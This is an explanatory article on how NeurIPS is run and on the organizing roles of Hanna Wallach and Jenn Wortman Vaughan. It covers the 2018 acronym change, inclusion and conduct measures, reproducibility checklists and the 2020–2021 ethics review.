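# Hanna Wallach and Jenn Wortman Vaughan as NeurIPS organizers: the new acronym, inclusion measures and ethics review

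## How NeurIPS is run, and the posts the two researchers held

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, is one of the largest annual conferences in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data. Held since 1987, it includes talks and poster sessions on new papers, invited lectures, tutorials, competitions and workshops. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research led the program in 2018 and the whole conference in 2019. Jenn Wortman Vaughan, also of Microsoft Research, was one of four program chairs in 2021. The conference changed its acronym from NIPS in November 2018, and between 2018 and 2021 its organizers introduced new rules on conduct, reproducibility and research ethics.

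Attendance at NeurIPS grew from 1,354 in 2010 to 8,648 in 2018 and 13,000 in 2019, according to a conference fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). About 26,000 people registered in 2025, most of them for San Diego and a few hundred for a second site in Mexico City. The 2026 conference has sites in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, according to its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026).

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a NeurIPS paper counts roughly as much as an article in a leading journal does in other sciences, and employers look for such papers when they hire. In NeurIPS's *opening remarks* (2017), that year's program chairs reported accepting 679 of 3,240 submissions, or 21 percent. Only 40 of the accepted papers were given a full talk. By 2025 submissions had grown more than sixfold, to 21,575, and the acceptance rate was about 25 percent. Attending the conference also matters.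 Allison Linn wrote in *Finding a community*, a Microsoft article about women in the field, that showing work to established researchers can be crucial for a newcomer trying to gain a foothold.

### From submission to decision

Authors submit papers anonymously and do not learn who reviews them. Under the current handbook from NeurIPS (2026), the main text may run to nine pages, and authors must attach a completed checklist on reproducibility, ethics and social impact. Everyone involved also declares conflicts of interest with relatives, PhD advisors and students, co-authors from the past three years, and recent employers. The reviewing software then keeps each paper away from people with a conflict.

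Reviewers can learn who wrote a paper because many authors post their papers online before review. The 2017 program chairs, including Wallach, found that authors had posted 43 percent of that year's submissions. The acceptance rate was 29 percent for posted papers and 15 percent for the rest. Among posted papers, it was 35 percent where the online version had been seen and 25 percent where it had not. Favoritism toward known names could explain these differences, but so could a tendency among authors to post their better papers. The chairs wrote on their slide only that many hypotheses fit the data.

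Reviewers then bid for the papers they want, and software combines the bids with a measure of expertise to match papers to reviewers. In 2017 the chairs allowed at most six papers per reviewer and at most two reviewers from the same institution per paper. They collected 9,747 reviews, almost exactly three per submission.

Area chairs rank above the reviewers, and each is responsible for a batch of papers (no more than 18 in 2017). AISTATS, a smaller machine learning conference that draws on NeurIPS's instructions, describes the job in its *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines*. An area chair weeds out ineligible papers, finds expert reviewers, chases those who don't respond, leads the discussion after the authors have replied to their reviews, and recommends acceptance or rejection. The recommendation rests partly on the area chair's own understanding of the paper, so it can differ from the average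 score. The 2026 program chairs wrote in NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that area chairs' judgment "largely determines our program". That year they also tried having area chairs write a first summary of the reviews before the authors replied.

In 2017, NeurIPS added a layer of 26 senior area chairs to oversee its 183 area chairs. According to AISTATS's *Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines*, which refer to NeurIPS's 2025 version, senior area chairs keep standards consistent across area chairs, discuss borderline papers, and review all proposed decisions with the program chairs.

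The program chairs make the final decisions, but they could not read all 21,575 papers submitted in 2025. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes what they did instead. Where reviewers disagreed with each other or with the area chair, the program chairs looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair. They also checked many of the papers whose scores and decisions did not match, but lacked the time to check them all. Some papers were accepted because an area chair argued for them against the reviewers. Others were rejected despite high scores because an area chair found a serious flaw after the authors' chance to reply had passed. When authors complained about this, the chairs answered that another round of replies would add weeks to a fixed schedule, and conceded that the process could not be perfect. The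 2021 program chairs, including Wortman Vaughan, measured how often a second committee would have decided differently.

### Who decides what

A non-profit, the Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation, owns the conference. Its trustees, the Foundation Board, decide matters that affect more than one year's conference, such as its name. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, has been the foundation's president since 1993. According to Wikipedia's *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, the board is made up of previous general chairs, but some seem to join before their year as chair ends. NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2019* (2019) lists Wallach among the board's twelve members in the year she was general chair, and *Foundation Board 2020* lists Marc'Aurelio Ranzato's term as starting in 2021, the year he was general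 chair.

The general chair is responsible for the whole conference in a given year. A large part of the job is putting together the organizing team. The two general chairs for 2022 began their year by asking for nominations to the organizing committees, as NeurIPS (2022) announced. A general chair can also push a policy, as Ranzato did in 2021 by leading the work on ethics guidelines, according to NeurIPS (2021).

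The program chairs run the call for papers, the review and the final decisions. They also pick the keynote speakers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues did for 2021 (*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Keynote Speakers*, 2021), and in 2017 they chose the three best papers. If they find that authors and reviewers have secretly cooperated, their ruling is final. On her website, Wortman Vaughan lists blog posts about her team's work in 2021. They cover the paper checklist, a move to new reviewing software, the speakers and panels, the ethics review process, and two experiments on peer review.

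Other chairs have narrower jobs:

- Tutorial chairs choose the introductory lectures. In 2017 Wortman Vaughan and Samuel Kaski took proposals by email, as they explained in *NIPS 2017 Call for Tutorials*. For 2026 their successors took 19 of 62.
- Workshop chairs oversee the selection of the smaller meetings that outside groups of researchers organize around a single subject.
- Diversity and inclusion chairs work on access to the conference and on how welcome people are once there.
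- Ethics review chairs manage a separate pool of reviewers, who look at papers that someone has flagged during ordinary review.

Ethics review chair is the newest of these posts. Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 committee had one. In 2021 there were two, Samy Bengio and Deborah Raji, according to NeurIPS's *Organizers*. By 2025 there were 641 ethics reviewers.

### The two researchers, and how WiML began

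Wallach and Wortman Vaughan belong to FATE, Microsoft Research's group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Wallach wrote her PhD at Cambridge on statistical models of text, then taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where she used machine learning to study social processes. Wortman Vaughan started in theory, proving results about learning algorithms and about markets of idealized people with well-defined preferences. She joined Microsoft's New York laboratory in 2012, as the only woman among thirteen men, and Wallach followed a year or two later.

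Wallach and Wortman Vaughan began doing research together around 2016. In a podcast that Microsoft Research (2025) released for the twentieth Women in Machine Learning workshop, Wortman Vaughan recalled hearing a panelist say that AI would soon take all the uncertainty out of decisions. She returned to New York furious, and the conversations that followed led the two to study "interpretable" models, whose workings people are supposed to be able to follow. Papers were calling models interpretable without testing them with people. The two and their colleagues ran controlled experiments with human participants and found that intuition about what makes a model interpretable is often wrong.

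A second project, with Ken Holstein, Hal Daumé III and Miro Dudík, was meant to produce software that checks whether a model treats groups of people fairly. Holstein first interviewed practitioners at Microsoft and elsewhere about what they needed. Many were not building the kind of predictive model that academics had in mind, and much of their difficulty was in collecting data. The team dropped the software plan and published a paper on the gap between research and practice. Wallach and Wortman Vaughan also worked on policy inside Microsoft. Wallach became co-chair of the company's working group on fairness in early 2018, the year she ran the NeurIPS program, and Wortman Vaughan led the working group on transparency.

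Their involvement in who attends NeurIPS began long before any of this. They met at the University of Pennsylvania, where Wallach was a visiting student and Wortman Vaughan was the only woman among twenty new PhD students in computer science. Both went to the 2005 conference, which had around 900 registrants. During its workshops at Whistler, a Canadian ski resort, five women, all PhD students, sat in a hotel room and marveled that there were five of them. They tried to list every woman they could think of in machine learning and got to about ten names.

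Back in Pennsylvania, the two worked out a plan over lunch. With Lisa Wainer, another of the five, they proposed a session of short research talks to the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. They wrote to the ten and found more names, and the final proposal had about 25. The Grace Hopper organizers rejected it, so the three students decided to hold their own event the day before the conference. The organizers put them in touch with the venue. About 100 women attended the first Women in Machine Learning (WiML) workshop in 2006, a full day of talks and posters.

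Not everyone thought the workshop was needed. Wallach remembered a dinner at which a machine learning researcher told her that women's experiences were no different from men's. About an hour later he described how out of place he had felt in the bar of a women's college, and she pointed out that he had just explained the reason for the workshop. The founders also needed new funding, because the University of Pennsylvania had paid for much of the first year but could not continue. They eventually got a grant from the US National Science Foundation.

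After two years alongside the Grace Hopper conference, WiML moved to NeurIPS in 2008. The founders wanted an audience for the research. The move also helped students. Because WiML paid travel costs for student presenters, those who came for the workshop could now afford the main conference, where they would already know some people. The proportion of women in the field changed slowly. The 2017 program chairs checked a random tenth of the submissions and found that 10 percent of the authors were women.

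WiML later set up a board, with Wallach as its first president, and became a non-profit. In 2025 it accepted 250 of more than 400 submissions, and it now runs a year-round mentoring program. Timnit Gebru later co-founded Black in AI while she was a postdoctoral researcher at the same Microsoft laboratory, and LatinX in AI and Queer in AI followed. NeurIPS calls these affinity groups. Both founders say WiML may be what they are proudest of in their careers, though Wortman Vaughan added that the community had kept it going and that the two could not take the credit.

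### The posts, year by year

| Year | Hanna Wallach | Jenn Wortman Vaughan |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | Workshop selection committee |
| 2017 | Program co-chair | Tutorials co-chair |
| 2018 | Program chair | Tutorials co-chair |
| 2019 | General chair; Foundation Board | Workshops chair |
| 2020 | Foundation Board | Workshop selection committee |
| 2021 | Foundation Board | Program co-chair |
| 2022–2024 | Foundation Board | |
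| 2025–2026 | Foundation's advisory board | |

Wallach's last year as a trustee was 2024, and she appears among the advisers from *Foundation Board 2025* onward.

Wallach was program chair of the 2018 conference, though people often describe her as a program co-chair, a lesser post. NeurIPS's *2018 Organizing Committee* (2018) lists her as "Program Chair" and three colleagues, Hugo Larochelle, Kristen Grauman and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, as "Program Co-chairs". The confusion may come from the year before, when she was a co-chair under Samy Bengio. The conference has since made the difference clearer by giving the lead program chair for 2024 the title "Senior Program Chair", which Wallach's biographies now use for her 2018 post.

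Bengio went from program chair in 2017 to general chair in 2018, and Wallach made the same move a year later. Larochelle, her co-chair in 2018, became program chair in 2019, according to NeurIPS's *2019 Organizing Committee* (2019). So the people running the 2019 conference had mostly been organizers during the previous year's troubles. The diversity and inclusion chairs for 2018 were Hal Daumé III, of the University of Maryland and Microsoft Research, and Katherine Heller of Duke University, who stayed on for 2019. Daumé was a close colleague who had worked with both women on the fairness interviews.

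Wortman Vaughan's position in 2021 was different from Wallach's in 2018. She was a co-chair with Yann Dauphin and Percy Liang, while Alina Beygelzimer was the program chair. All four signed their public announcements together as "Program Chairs", so it is hard to credit any one decision of that year to Wortman Vaughan alone.

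## 2018 and 2019: the new acronym, inclusion measures and reproducibility checks

The acronym NIPS caused trouble because "nips" is English slang for nipples and also a slur for Japanese people. Some attendees played on the first meaning at the 2017 conference in Long Beach, California. An unofficial event beforehand was called TITS, and people wore T-shirts reading "my NIPS are NP-hard", a pun on a technical term for very difficult computing problems. Elon Musk reportedly made a similar joke. He was speaking at an associated event, not as a keynote speaker, according to a correction in Gizmodo's *‘NIPS’ AI Conference Changes Name Following Protests Over Gross Acronym*. The Register's *Top AI conference NIPS won't change its name amid growing protest* reported that an academic also made a rape joke on stage.

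Days after the conference, the statistician Kristian Lum published a blog post about sexual harassment by men in her field. Leek (2017), in *This is a brave post and everyone in statistics should read it*, wrote that her post had already started discussions among the biostatistics faculty at Johns Hopkins University. Misconduct allegations against two well-known researchers became public around the same time. According to Kahn (2019), in *Sexual Harassment Issues Highlighted at a Leading A.I. Conference*, one lost his job at Google and the other resigned from the University of Minnesota.

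In March 2018, professors and students at Johns Hopkins wrote to the conference's board. More than 120 people signed the letter, according to Madan's *'NIPS' AI Conference Changes Name*. They wrote that one laboratory at the university had already banned its members from taking part in that year's conference. They asked for a new name and for a code of conduct that spelled out the consequences of harassment. They described the name change as the more radical step, and as a symbol that would work only alongside other changes. In April the board announced that it was considering the idea.

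### The survey and the October decision

In August 2018 the organizers sent a questionnaire to 23,300 people who had attended at least once in the previous five years. It asked whether the conference's name should change and what might replace it. About one in ten (2,270 people) answered. The Register published the full counts, which are given below with the two levels of agreement added together, and likewise the two levels of disagreement.

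| Respondents | For a change | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (294) | 130 (44%) | 47 (16%) | 117 (40%) |
| Men (1,881) | 530 (28%) | 322 (17%) | 1,029 (55%) |
| Other or not disclosed (95) | 14 (15%) | 9 (9%) | 72 (76%) |
| All (2,270) | 674 (30%) | 378 (17%) | 1,218 (54%) |

Women were more favorable than men but close to evenly split, and the gap of 13 answers between women for and against is small enough to be chance. Men in Europe and Asia were especially opposed, according to Quartz's *So you think being called NIPS SUX?*, possibly because the acronym means little in other languages. North Americans, especially women, were more receptive.

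Respondents suggested many replacement names, but the organizers ruled out most of them because a brand already used them, another conference had something similar, or they were offensive in some language. Packt Hub reported that a second poll, on six finalists, produced no favorite.

In late October the board announced that it would keep the name "for now", citing a lack of consensus, and said it preferred to focus on practical measures. It also denied that the name had ever been a deliberate double entendre. The founders chose it in 1987, and the board cited the Oxford English Dictionary as evidence that the slang for a body part came later. This addressed the founders' intent but not the ethnic slur, which is decades older than the conference.

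Some women who answered the survey agreed with the board. One found it offensive that the board would rename a meeting over an adolescent reference to women's bodies, because this treated her as a woman first and a scientist second. Another had been harassed by male academics and wanted the problem discussed, but not in this way. A third respondent called a new name a nice gesture but preferred subsidized childcare and more travel awards. But another respondent begged for a change and reported being embarrassed every time the name came up.

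### The objections, and how well they hold

Witten, Fertig and colleagues (2018) gave the fullest criticism in *What's in a name?*, a short paper they wrote that November, shortly before the board changed its mind. The other two authors were Anima Anandkumar, of the California Institute of Technology and Nvidia, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google.

They argued first that the sample was biased, because a survey of past attendees leaves out anyone the name or the culture around it had discouraged from attending or kept out of the field. This is a good objection, and reanalyzing the answers cannot fix it. The small number of women among the respondents matters less, as the four authors conceded, because women's answers can be examined separately. Even if men's and women's answers had been given equal weight, support would have risen only to about 36 percent, with 47 percent opposed.

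The four authors also objected to deciding the question by numbers. They wrote that an issue that hurts a minority should not go to a majority vote. The board had noted that about as many women opposed a change as wanted one. The authors thought this gave a person who felt marginalized by the name the same weight as a person who merely preferred to keep it. They compared the two possible mistakes to false positives and false negatives in statistics, which analysts weight by how much harm each does.

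Terrence Sejnowski, the foundation's president, told The Register that the board had "focused almost exclusively on the responses and comments from female respondents". If so, the board did not simply follow the male majority. The criticism still applies to how it read the women's answers, though much depends on what the "no" answers meant. Some of the women who opposed a change said the change itself would demean them, which is more than a preference for the status quo. The survey could not measure how strongly either group would be affected.

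The paper's third objection was that the board had offered a false choice, since it could change the name and also improve the conference in other ways. By the end of the year, the board had done both.

Reports of intimidation came from both camps. Witten and colleagues wrote that women who publicly supported a change, including some of the authors, had received abuse and physical threats. A PhD student at a leading laboratory told The Register that senior male colleagues had warned everyone there to stay out of the protest. A year later, the psychologist Steven Pinker criticized the change on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Researchers then told the two men that they could not voice such views without risking their careers. Aaronson said they included women in machine learning. All these accounts come from people who chose to write in, so they are weak evidence of how common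 the pressure was on either side, but they give a reason to doubt that public statements reflected what the field thought.

In *NIPS vs. NeurIPS*, Pinker supported strong measures against harassment but thought the acronym had nothing to do with it. He argued that the conference should condemn people who make demeaning puns and leave an innocent word alone. He also thought it insulting to women to treat anything remotely sexual as a danger to them, and believed the episode had made academia look foolish to outsiders. His claim that "nip" is not a sexual word is weak, since the T-shirts and the pre-conference event show that people in the field used it as one. His argument for blaming the people who make the puns is better. Commenters on the blog replied that a new acronym was a small inconvenience, and the mathematician Gil Kalai wrote that women's views should count for more on what is insulting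 to women.

### The reversal of November 16

Anandkumar started an online petition, *#ProtestNIPS*, on October 24, 2018. It reused most of the Johns Hopkins letter, added criticisms of the survey from Daniela Witten's tweets, and eventually gathered 2,052 supporters. According to Synced's *Name Flip-Flop*, Dean and Ian Goodfellow, a prominent machine learning researcher, signed it, and Recursion Pharma, a conference sponsor, said it was withdrawing its support.

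The replacement came from outside the board's polls. Peter Henderson, a PhD student, bought the address neurips.com, set up a parallel conference site there, and offered to hand it over whenever the board was ready to switch. People began to use the name NeurIPS, and the board adopted it on November 16, about two weeks before the conference. The board wrote in its letter that the name had "sprung up organically" and that it had been considering alternatives when it noticed the support. The conference moved its website to neurips.cc, put the new acronym on its signs and program booklet, asked sponsors to follow, and said it would pay for a new logo. Henderson donated his address to the foundation. The conference kept its full name.

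The letter did not mention the petition, but the protest is by far the most likely explanation for the change, because the board had found no consensus for any new name in October and had no new survey in November. Anandkumar called the result a compromise and told Gizmodo she was disappointed that it had taken so much effort.

Wallach was program chair at the time, which gave her no authority over the name. It is less clear whether she also had a vote on the board. The foundation's tax return for the year to May 2018, which Siviq's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc* reproduces, lists seven executive board members and three officers, and she is not among them. The next return names only the officers. She is on the list for 2019, so she joined after May 2018, but it could have been before or after the November decision. The press coverage quotes Sejnowski and the board's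 letters, but no public statement by her on the acronym. There is so far no good basis for crediting her with the new acronym or blaming her for the delay.

### Conduct, childcare and travel money in 2018

The practical measures started before the dispute over the name reached its peak. After the 2017 conference, the machine learning researcher who writes as Smerity argued in *Bias not just in datasets* that every conference now needed a code of conduct, with staff and procedures to enforce it. Smerity also called it a travesty that such a large, well-funded conference had no day care.

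For 2018 the conference introduced a new code of conduct and created two posts for diversity and inclusion chairs, held by Daumé and Heller. It offered on-site childcare in Montreal and kept the mothers' room that WiML had started. It also planned mentoring breakfasts for women and extended its long-standing support for WiML to newer groups, including Black in AI, Queer in AI, LatinX in AI and Jews in ML. According to NeurIPS's *Diversity & Inclusion*, the chairs had four volunteer advisers, William Agnew, Timnit Gebru, Shakir Mohamed and Alice Oh.

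On December 4 the conference held a town hall where attendees could question organizers, board members and leaders of the affinity groups. According to NeurIPS's *Inclusion and Diversity Town Hall*, it was also meant to find out what attendees wanted the conference to do first.

Ariel Herbert-Voss, a PhD student at Harvard, thought that a code of conduct, childcare, travel scholarships and accessible venues would do more than a new name, and told The Register she was pleased with the board's progress on all of them. But Reshama Shaikh, a data scientist who had helped draft a code for another organization, called the conference's version "bare bones minimal" on how it would handle violations. She had written to the board in May to offer help and waited five months for an answer. By then, she was told, the inclusion team had already taken the code to a lawyer and the program chair. The program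 chair was presumably Wallach, though the article does not name her, and nothing else in the coverage suggests she may have had a part in that year's measures.

The foundation's tax returns list grants to individuals, which pay for travel and lodging for people who could not otherwise afford to attend. These grants came to $226,000 in the year that included the 2017 conference and rose 70 percent to $383,300 the next year, according to Siviq. The foundation could have afforded more, since it took in $3.7 million more than it spent that second year.

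It is harder to tell whether the conference became better for attendees. The organizers surveyed attendees after the 2017 scandals, and many reported sexual harassment and a sexist atmosphere. Kahn wrote that many women found the 2018 conference more welcoming and credited the new acronym and the conduct policy. But he gave no numbers, and so many things changed at once that nobody could separate their effects.

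The conference kept growing despite the dispute. It received 4,854 submissions in 2018 and accepted 1,010 of them, or 20.8 percent, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *NeurIPS 2018 Conference Review*. Registration sold out in under twelve minutes that autumn, when the conference was still called NIPS.

### The 2019 conference under Wallach

In 2019 the conference moved to Vancouver, with Wallach as general chair and Wortman Vaughan in charge of workshops. Submissions rose to 6,743, of which 1,428 were accepted, and attendance grew by half.

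Most of the inclusion measures continued. The program book from NeurIPS (2019) shows two childcare rooms, two nursing rooms, a room for prayer and meditation, and quiet spaces for the closing reception. Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech joined Heller as inclusion chair, replacing Daumé, and the conference held another town hall. The affinity groups showed their posters during the opening reception, when all the attendees were in the building.

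The main new feature was a program of 15 evening "socials", small gatherings based on a shared interest. The organizers said growth had made it hard for people to find colleagues working on similar things. Many socials were technical, but others dealt with disability, well-being, women in AI, and researchers who had not yet started a PhD. As general chair, Wallach was responsible for the committee that did all this, though the program book does not show who had each idea.

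The psychologist Celeste Kidd gave the opening keynote, mostly about how people form beliefs. At the end she spoke about her own experience of sexual harassment, at a conference where people remembered a joke about rape made on stage two years earlier. She also addressed men who said they were now afraid to mentor women in case an innocent mistake ended their careers. She told them they had been misled, because in the vast majority of cases women complain only about egregious conduct. The audience gave her a standing ovation.

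The organizers had less control over visas than over childcare or the code of conduct. In 2017, US travel bans and slow embassies had kept some researchers away. Smerity quoted a tweet by the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell about a man who presented to the Black in AI workshop from Ethiopia, over a connection so poor that the audience could not quite make out his words. Holding the conference in Canada did not solve the problem. Canada refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who had planned to attend in 2019, many of them for the Black in AI workshop.

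### Reproducibility checks

The 2019 committee also had two new reproducibility chairs, Joelle Pineau, of McGill University and Facebook's AI laboratory, and Koustuv Sinha, of McGill. A result is reproducible if other researchers can obtain it from the same data and methods. Attempts to do this in machine learning often fail because the paper leaves out details, such as how many times the authors ran an experiment or how they chose a model's settings. Pineau had spoken about the problem in a keynote at the 2018 conference, whose program Wallach led.

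The program had three parts. Under a new policy, the conference expected authors to release the code for accepted papers with experiments, but did not reject papers without it. When submitting, authors also filled in a checklist that covered, for instance, whether they had described their data, reported the variation between runs, and said what computers they had used. Finally, in a community challenge, volunteers picked accepted papers and tried to reproduce the results.

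About half of the papers accepted in 2018 came with code, and about three quarters did in 2019. Code sharing was already becoming more common across the field, so the policy was not responsible for the whole rise. Releasing code also doesn't guarantee reproducibility, since the code may not run or may not produce the numbers in the paper. About a third of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them judge a submission. In the challenge, volunteers signed up to test more than 170 papers. They chose the papers themselves, so their results could not give a failure rate for the whole conference.

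Pineau and Sinha led this work with the year's program chairs, and Wallach was involved as general chair of the committee they served on. Alina Beygelzimer, one of the program co-chairs, also led the program in 2021, when the reproducibility questions became part of a broader paper checklist.

### The inclusion measures since 2019

The code of conduct, the affinity groups and the inclusion chairs outlasted the committees that introduced them. In a later statement prompted by arguments on social media, NeurIPS warned that it could bar people who broke the code from future events, a definite penalty of the sort the Johns Hopkins letter had asked for in 2018. Visa problems also continued, and were one reason NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025.

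The best-known test of the code of conduct was a keynote that Rosalind Picard, a professor at MIT, gave at the conference in Vancouver in December 2024. One of her slides was about a student expelled from a university for using AI. It identified the student as Chinese and quoted the student's excuse that nobody at school had taught them morals or values. A note on the slide added that most Chinese people Picard knew were honest. During the questions, an attendee pointed out that this was the only time she had mentioned anyone's nationality and asked her to remove the reference. NeurIPS said publicly that the remark generalized about Chinese scholars and did not fit its code of conduct, and that it was taking the matter up with her. Picard apologized and agreed that the student's nationality had been irrelevant to her point.

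## 2020 and 2021: impact statements, the paper checklist and ethics review

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require every submission to include a "broader impact statement" on the good and bad effects the research might have on society. The program chairs that year were Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who became general chair in 2021. Neither Wallach nor Wortman Vaughan was among them. The requirement resembled a proposal that the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues had made in 2018 for all computing research. The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

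### The 2020 pilot and Wallach's keynote

The conference also tried out an ethics review in 2020. Iason Gabriel of DeepMind led it, with a pool of 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in subjects such as AI policy and fairness. Ordinary reviewers could flag any paper that raised ethical concerns, but the ethics reviewers saw it only if its technical reviews were strong. They reviewed thirteen papers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions, such as rewriting the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset. It presumably accepted the other two unchanged.

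Sources disagree on whether a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds alone in 2020. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues wrote in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022) that this became possible only in 2021. But the 2020 organizers, in an account quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), reported that four papers were "rejected because of ethical considerations". All thirteen papers had strong technical reviews, so ethics must have decided those four cases.

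The mistake probably comes from the frequently asked questions for authors, where NeurIPS (2020) promised not to reject a paper "solely on the basis of the Broader Impact Section". That promise covered only the statement, and the call for papers still allowed rejection if the research itself raised ethical concerns. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, thought that the two texts together could cause confusion.

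The Computational Complexity post, from a blog on theoretical computer science, raised a different worry. Its author accepted that the four rejections could be legitimate if the researchers had broken professional ethics or relied on biased data, but saw a fine line between that and rejecting papers for their research questions. Outsiders could not tell which had happened because the organizers had not published their criteria.

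The new measures divided researchers, who debated them at a full-day workshop at the conference on December 12, 2020. According to the workshop page from NeurIPS (2020), supporters saw the measures as a first step toward protecting people whom AI research might harm, while others doubted that AI researchers were well placed to judge the social effects of their own work. Wallach gave the half-hour opening keynote, and a panel on ethics in peer review followed, with Gabriel and Hecht among the speakers. Campbell (2021), one of the organizers, explained in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* that they had wanted a longer and more structured discussion than social media allowed. The 2021 program chairs listed the workshop among their sources but did not single out any talk, so how much Wallach's keynote influenced them is unknown.

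### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, about a paragraph. Around 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The share was 25 percent for theory papers and 1 percent for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, which won one of that year's best paper awards. That statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

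Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to see whether authors dwelt on the benefits. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They admitted that this measure is crude, because an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. But Nanayakkara and colleagues noticed a similar tendency when they read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted the passages by theme. Some authors left out harms, and others added a brief caveat about misuse at the end. Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30 percent of statements, compared with 24 percent for bias and 19 percent for privacy. Some authors never explained what greater efficiency would do for anyone outside their field.

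Authors had little reason to do more with their impact statements, because NeurIPS set no standard of quality and gave little official guidance. In a small survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, which Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on their statement.

Other fields had run into the same difficulties. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which nanoscientists applying for British research grants had to list the risks of their projects. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and they later told interviewers that they had lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. Prunkl and colleagues also pointed out that NeurIPS authors wrote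 their statements after finishing the research, when it was too late to change its direction. They feared that a separate section would make ethics look like a formality to complete at the end.

### The 2021 paper checklist

Wortman Vaughan and the other 2021 program chairs reviewed the previous year's author survey and talked to researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more freedom in how they wrote about it. Their solution was a single checklist that expanded on the 2019 reproducibility questions and added others on research ethics and harm to society (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*).

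The chairs put the checklist in the paper template so that authors would see the questions while they were still writing. The answers appeared at the end of the submission, where reviewers could see them. The questions included "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" and "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors also had to state whether they had included "the code, data, and instructions needed to reproduce the main experimental results". They answered yes, no or "n/a", and could add a short justification and point to the relevant part of the paper.

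The chairs generally preferred "yes" answers on the checklist, but they expected some "no" answers and did not treat them as grounds for rejection. They also planned to tell reviewers to reward authors who were open about limitations and possible harms. Otherwise, authors might have answered "yes" falsely for fear that an honest "no" would lead to rejection.

The chairs tested the checklist questions on volunteers and took ideas, and sometimes exact wording, from earlier schemes. Wallach and Wortman Vaughan had written one of these, datasheets for datasets, with Gebru, Daumé and others. It is a set of standard questions about how a dataset was made.

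The separate impact section was no longer required. Authors could discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Ashurst and colleagues objected that authors could use the ninth page for something else, so discussing harms now left less space for the rest of the paper. They granted that the old arrangement also had a drawback, because it separated the discussion from the research.

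Far fewer papers discussed their impact after the change. Liu and colleagues searched the accepted 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 (32.9 percent). In 2020 about 90 percent of accepted papers had at least attempted one. The comparison probably exaggerates the decline, because many of the 2020 statements were perfunctory. Authors in 2021 could also justify their answers in the checklist, which they did not have to publish with the final paper.

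### The ethics guidelines

The program chairs wrote the checklist, but a separate committee drafted the ethics guidelines that came out the same year. According to *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021), the Foundation Board asked Ranzato, as general chair, to form the committee. Its other members were Gabriel, the AI ethics researchers Kate Crawford and Deborah Raji, the legal scholars Jeanne Fromer and Amanda Levendowski, and the machine learning researchers Samy Bengio and Alina Beygelzimer. Wortman Vaughan was not a member, but the program chairs commented on the guidelines, as did members of the board, on which Wallach sat.

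The committee started from guidance that NeurIPS had shared only with the ethics reviewers in 2020. Authors could now read the criteria before they submitted. The first part of the guidelines covered effects on society, such as whether a method could injure living beings or seriously damage the environment. The second covered the conduct of research, including whether a dataset contained personal information or encoded bias against a group.

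### From a reviewer's flag to a decision

In December 2021, the ethics review chairs, Samy Bengio and Raji, and the four program chairs published a frank account of the process, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*.

Before the process began, the organizers recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many of them from outside machine learning. Ordinary reviewers ticked a box on the review form to raise a concern and could choose from seven areas, such as privacy, discrimination and legal compliance. Area chairs could also flag papers. Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, about 3 percent.

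An algorithm then assigned two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise to each flagged paper and spread the work evenly, so that each reviewer had four or five papers on average. Unlike in 2020, they reviewed flagged papers of any technical quality, because the organizers wanted every author to benefit from the advice. The reviewers' expertise did not match the flagged issues very well. Ninety-two reviewers knew about discrimination and bias, an issue in 34 flagged papers, but only 13 knew about legal compliance, an issue in 28.

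The ethics reviewers worked while authors were replying to their ordinary reviews. Authors could already see that someone had flagged their paper, but they could not yet see the ethics reviews. Once the ethics reviews arrived, authors, ordinary reviewers and the area chair could discuss them with the ethics reviewers. Authors responded to 31 percent of the 452 ethics reviews.

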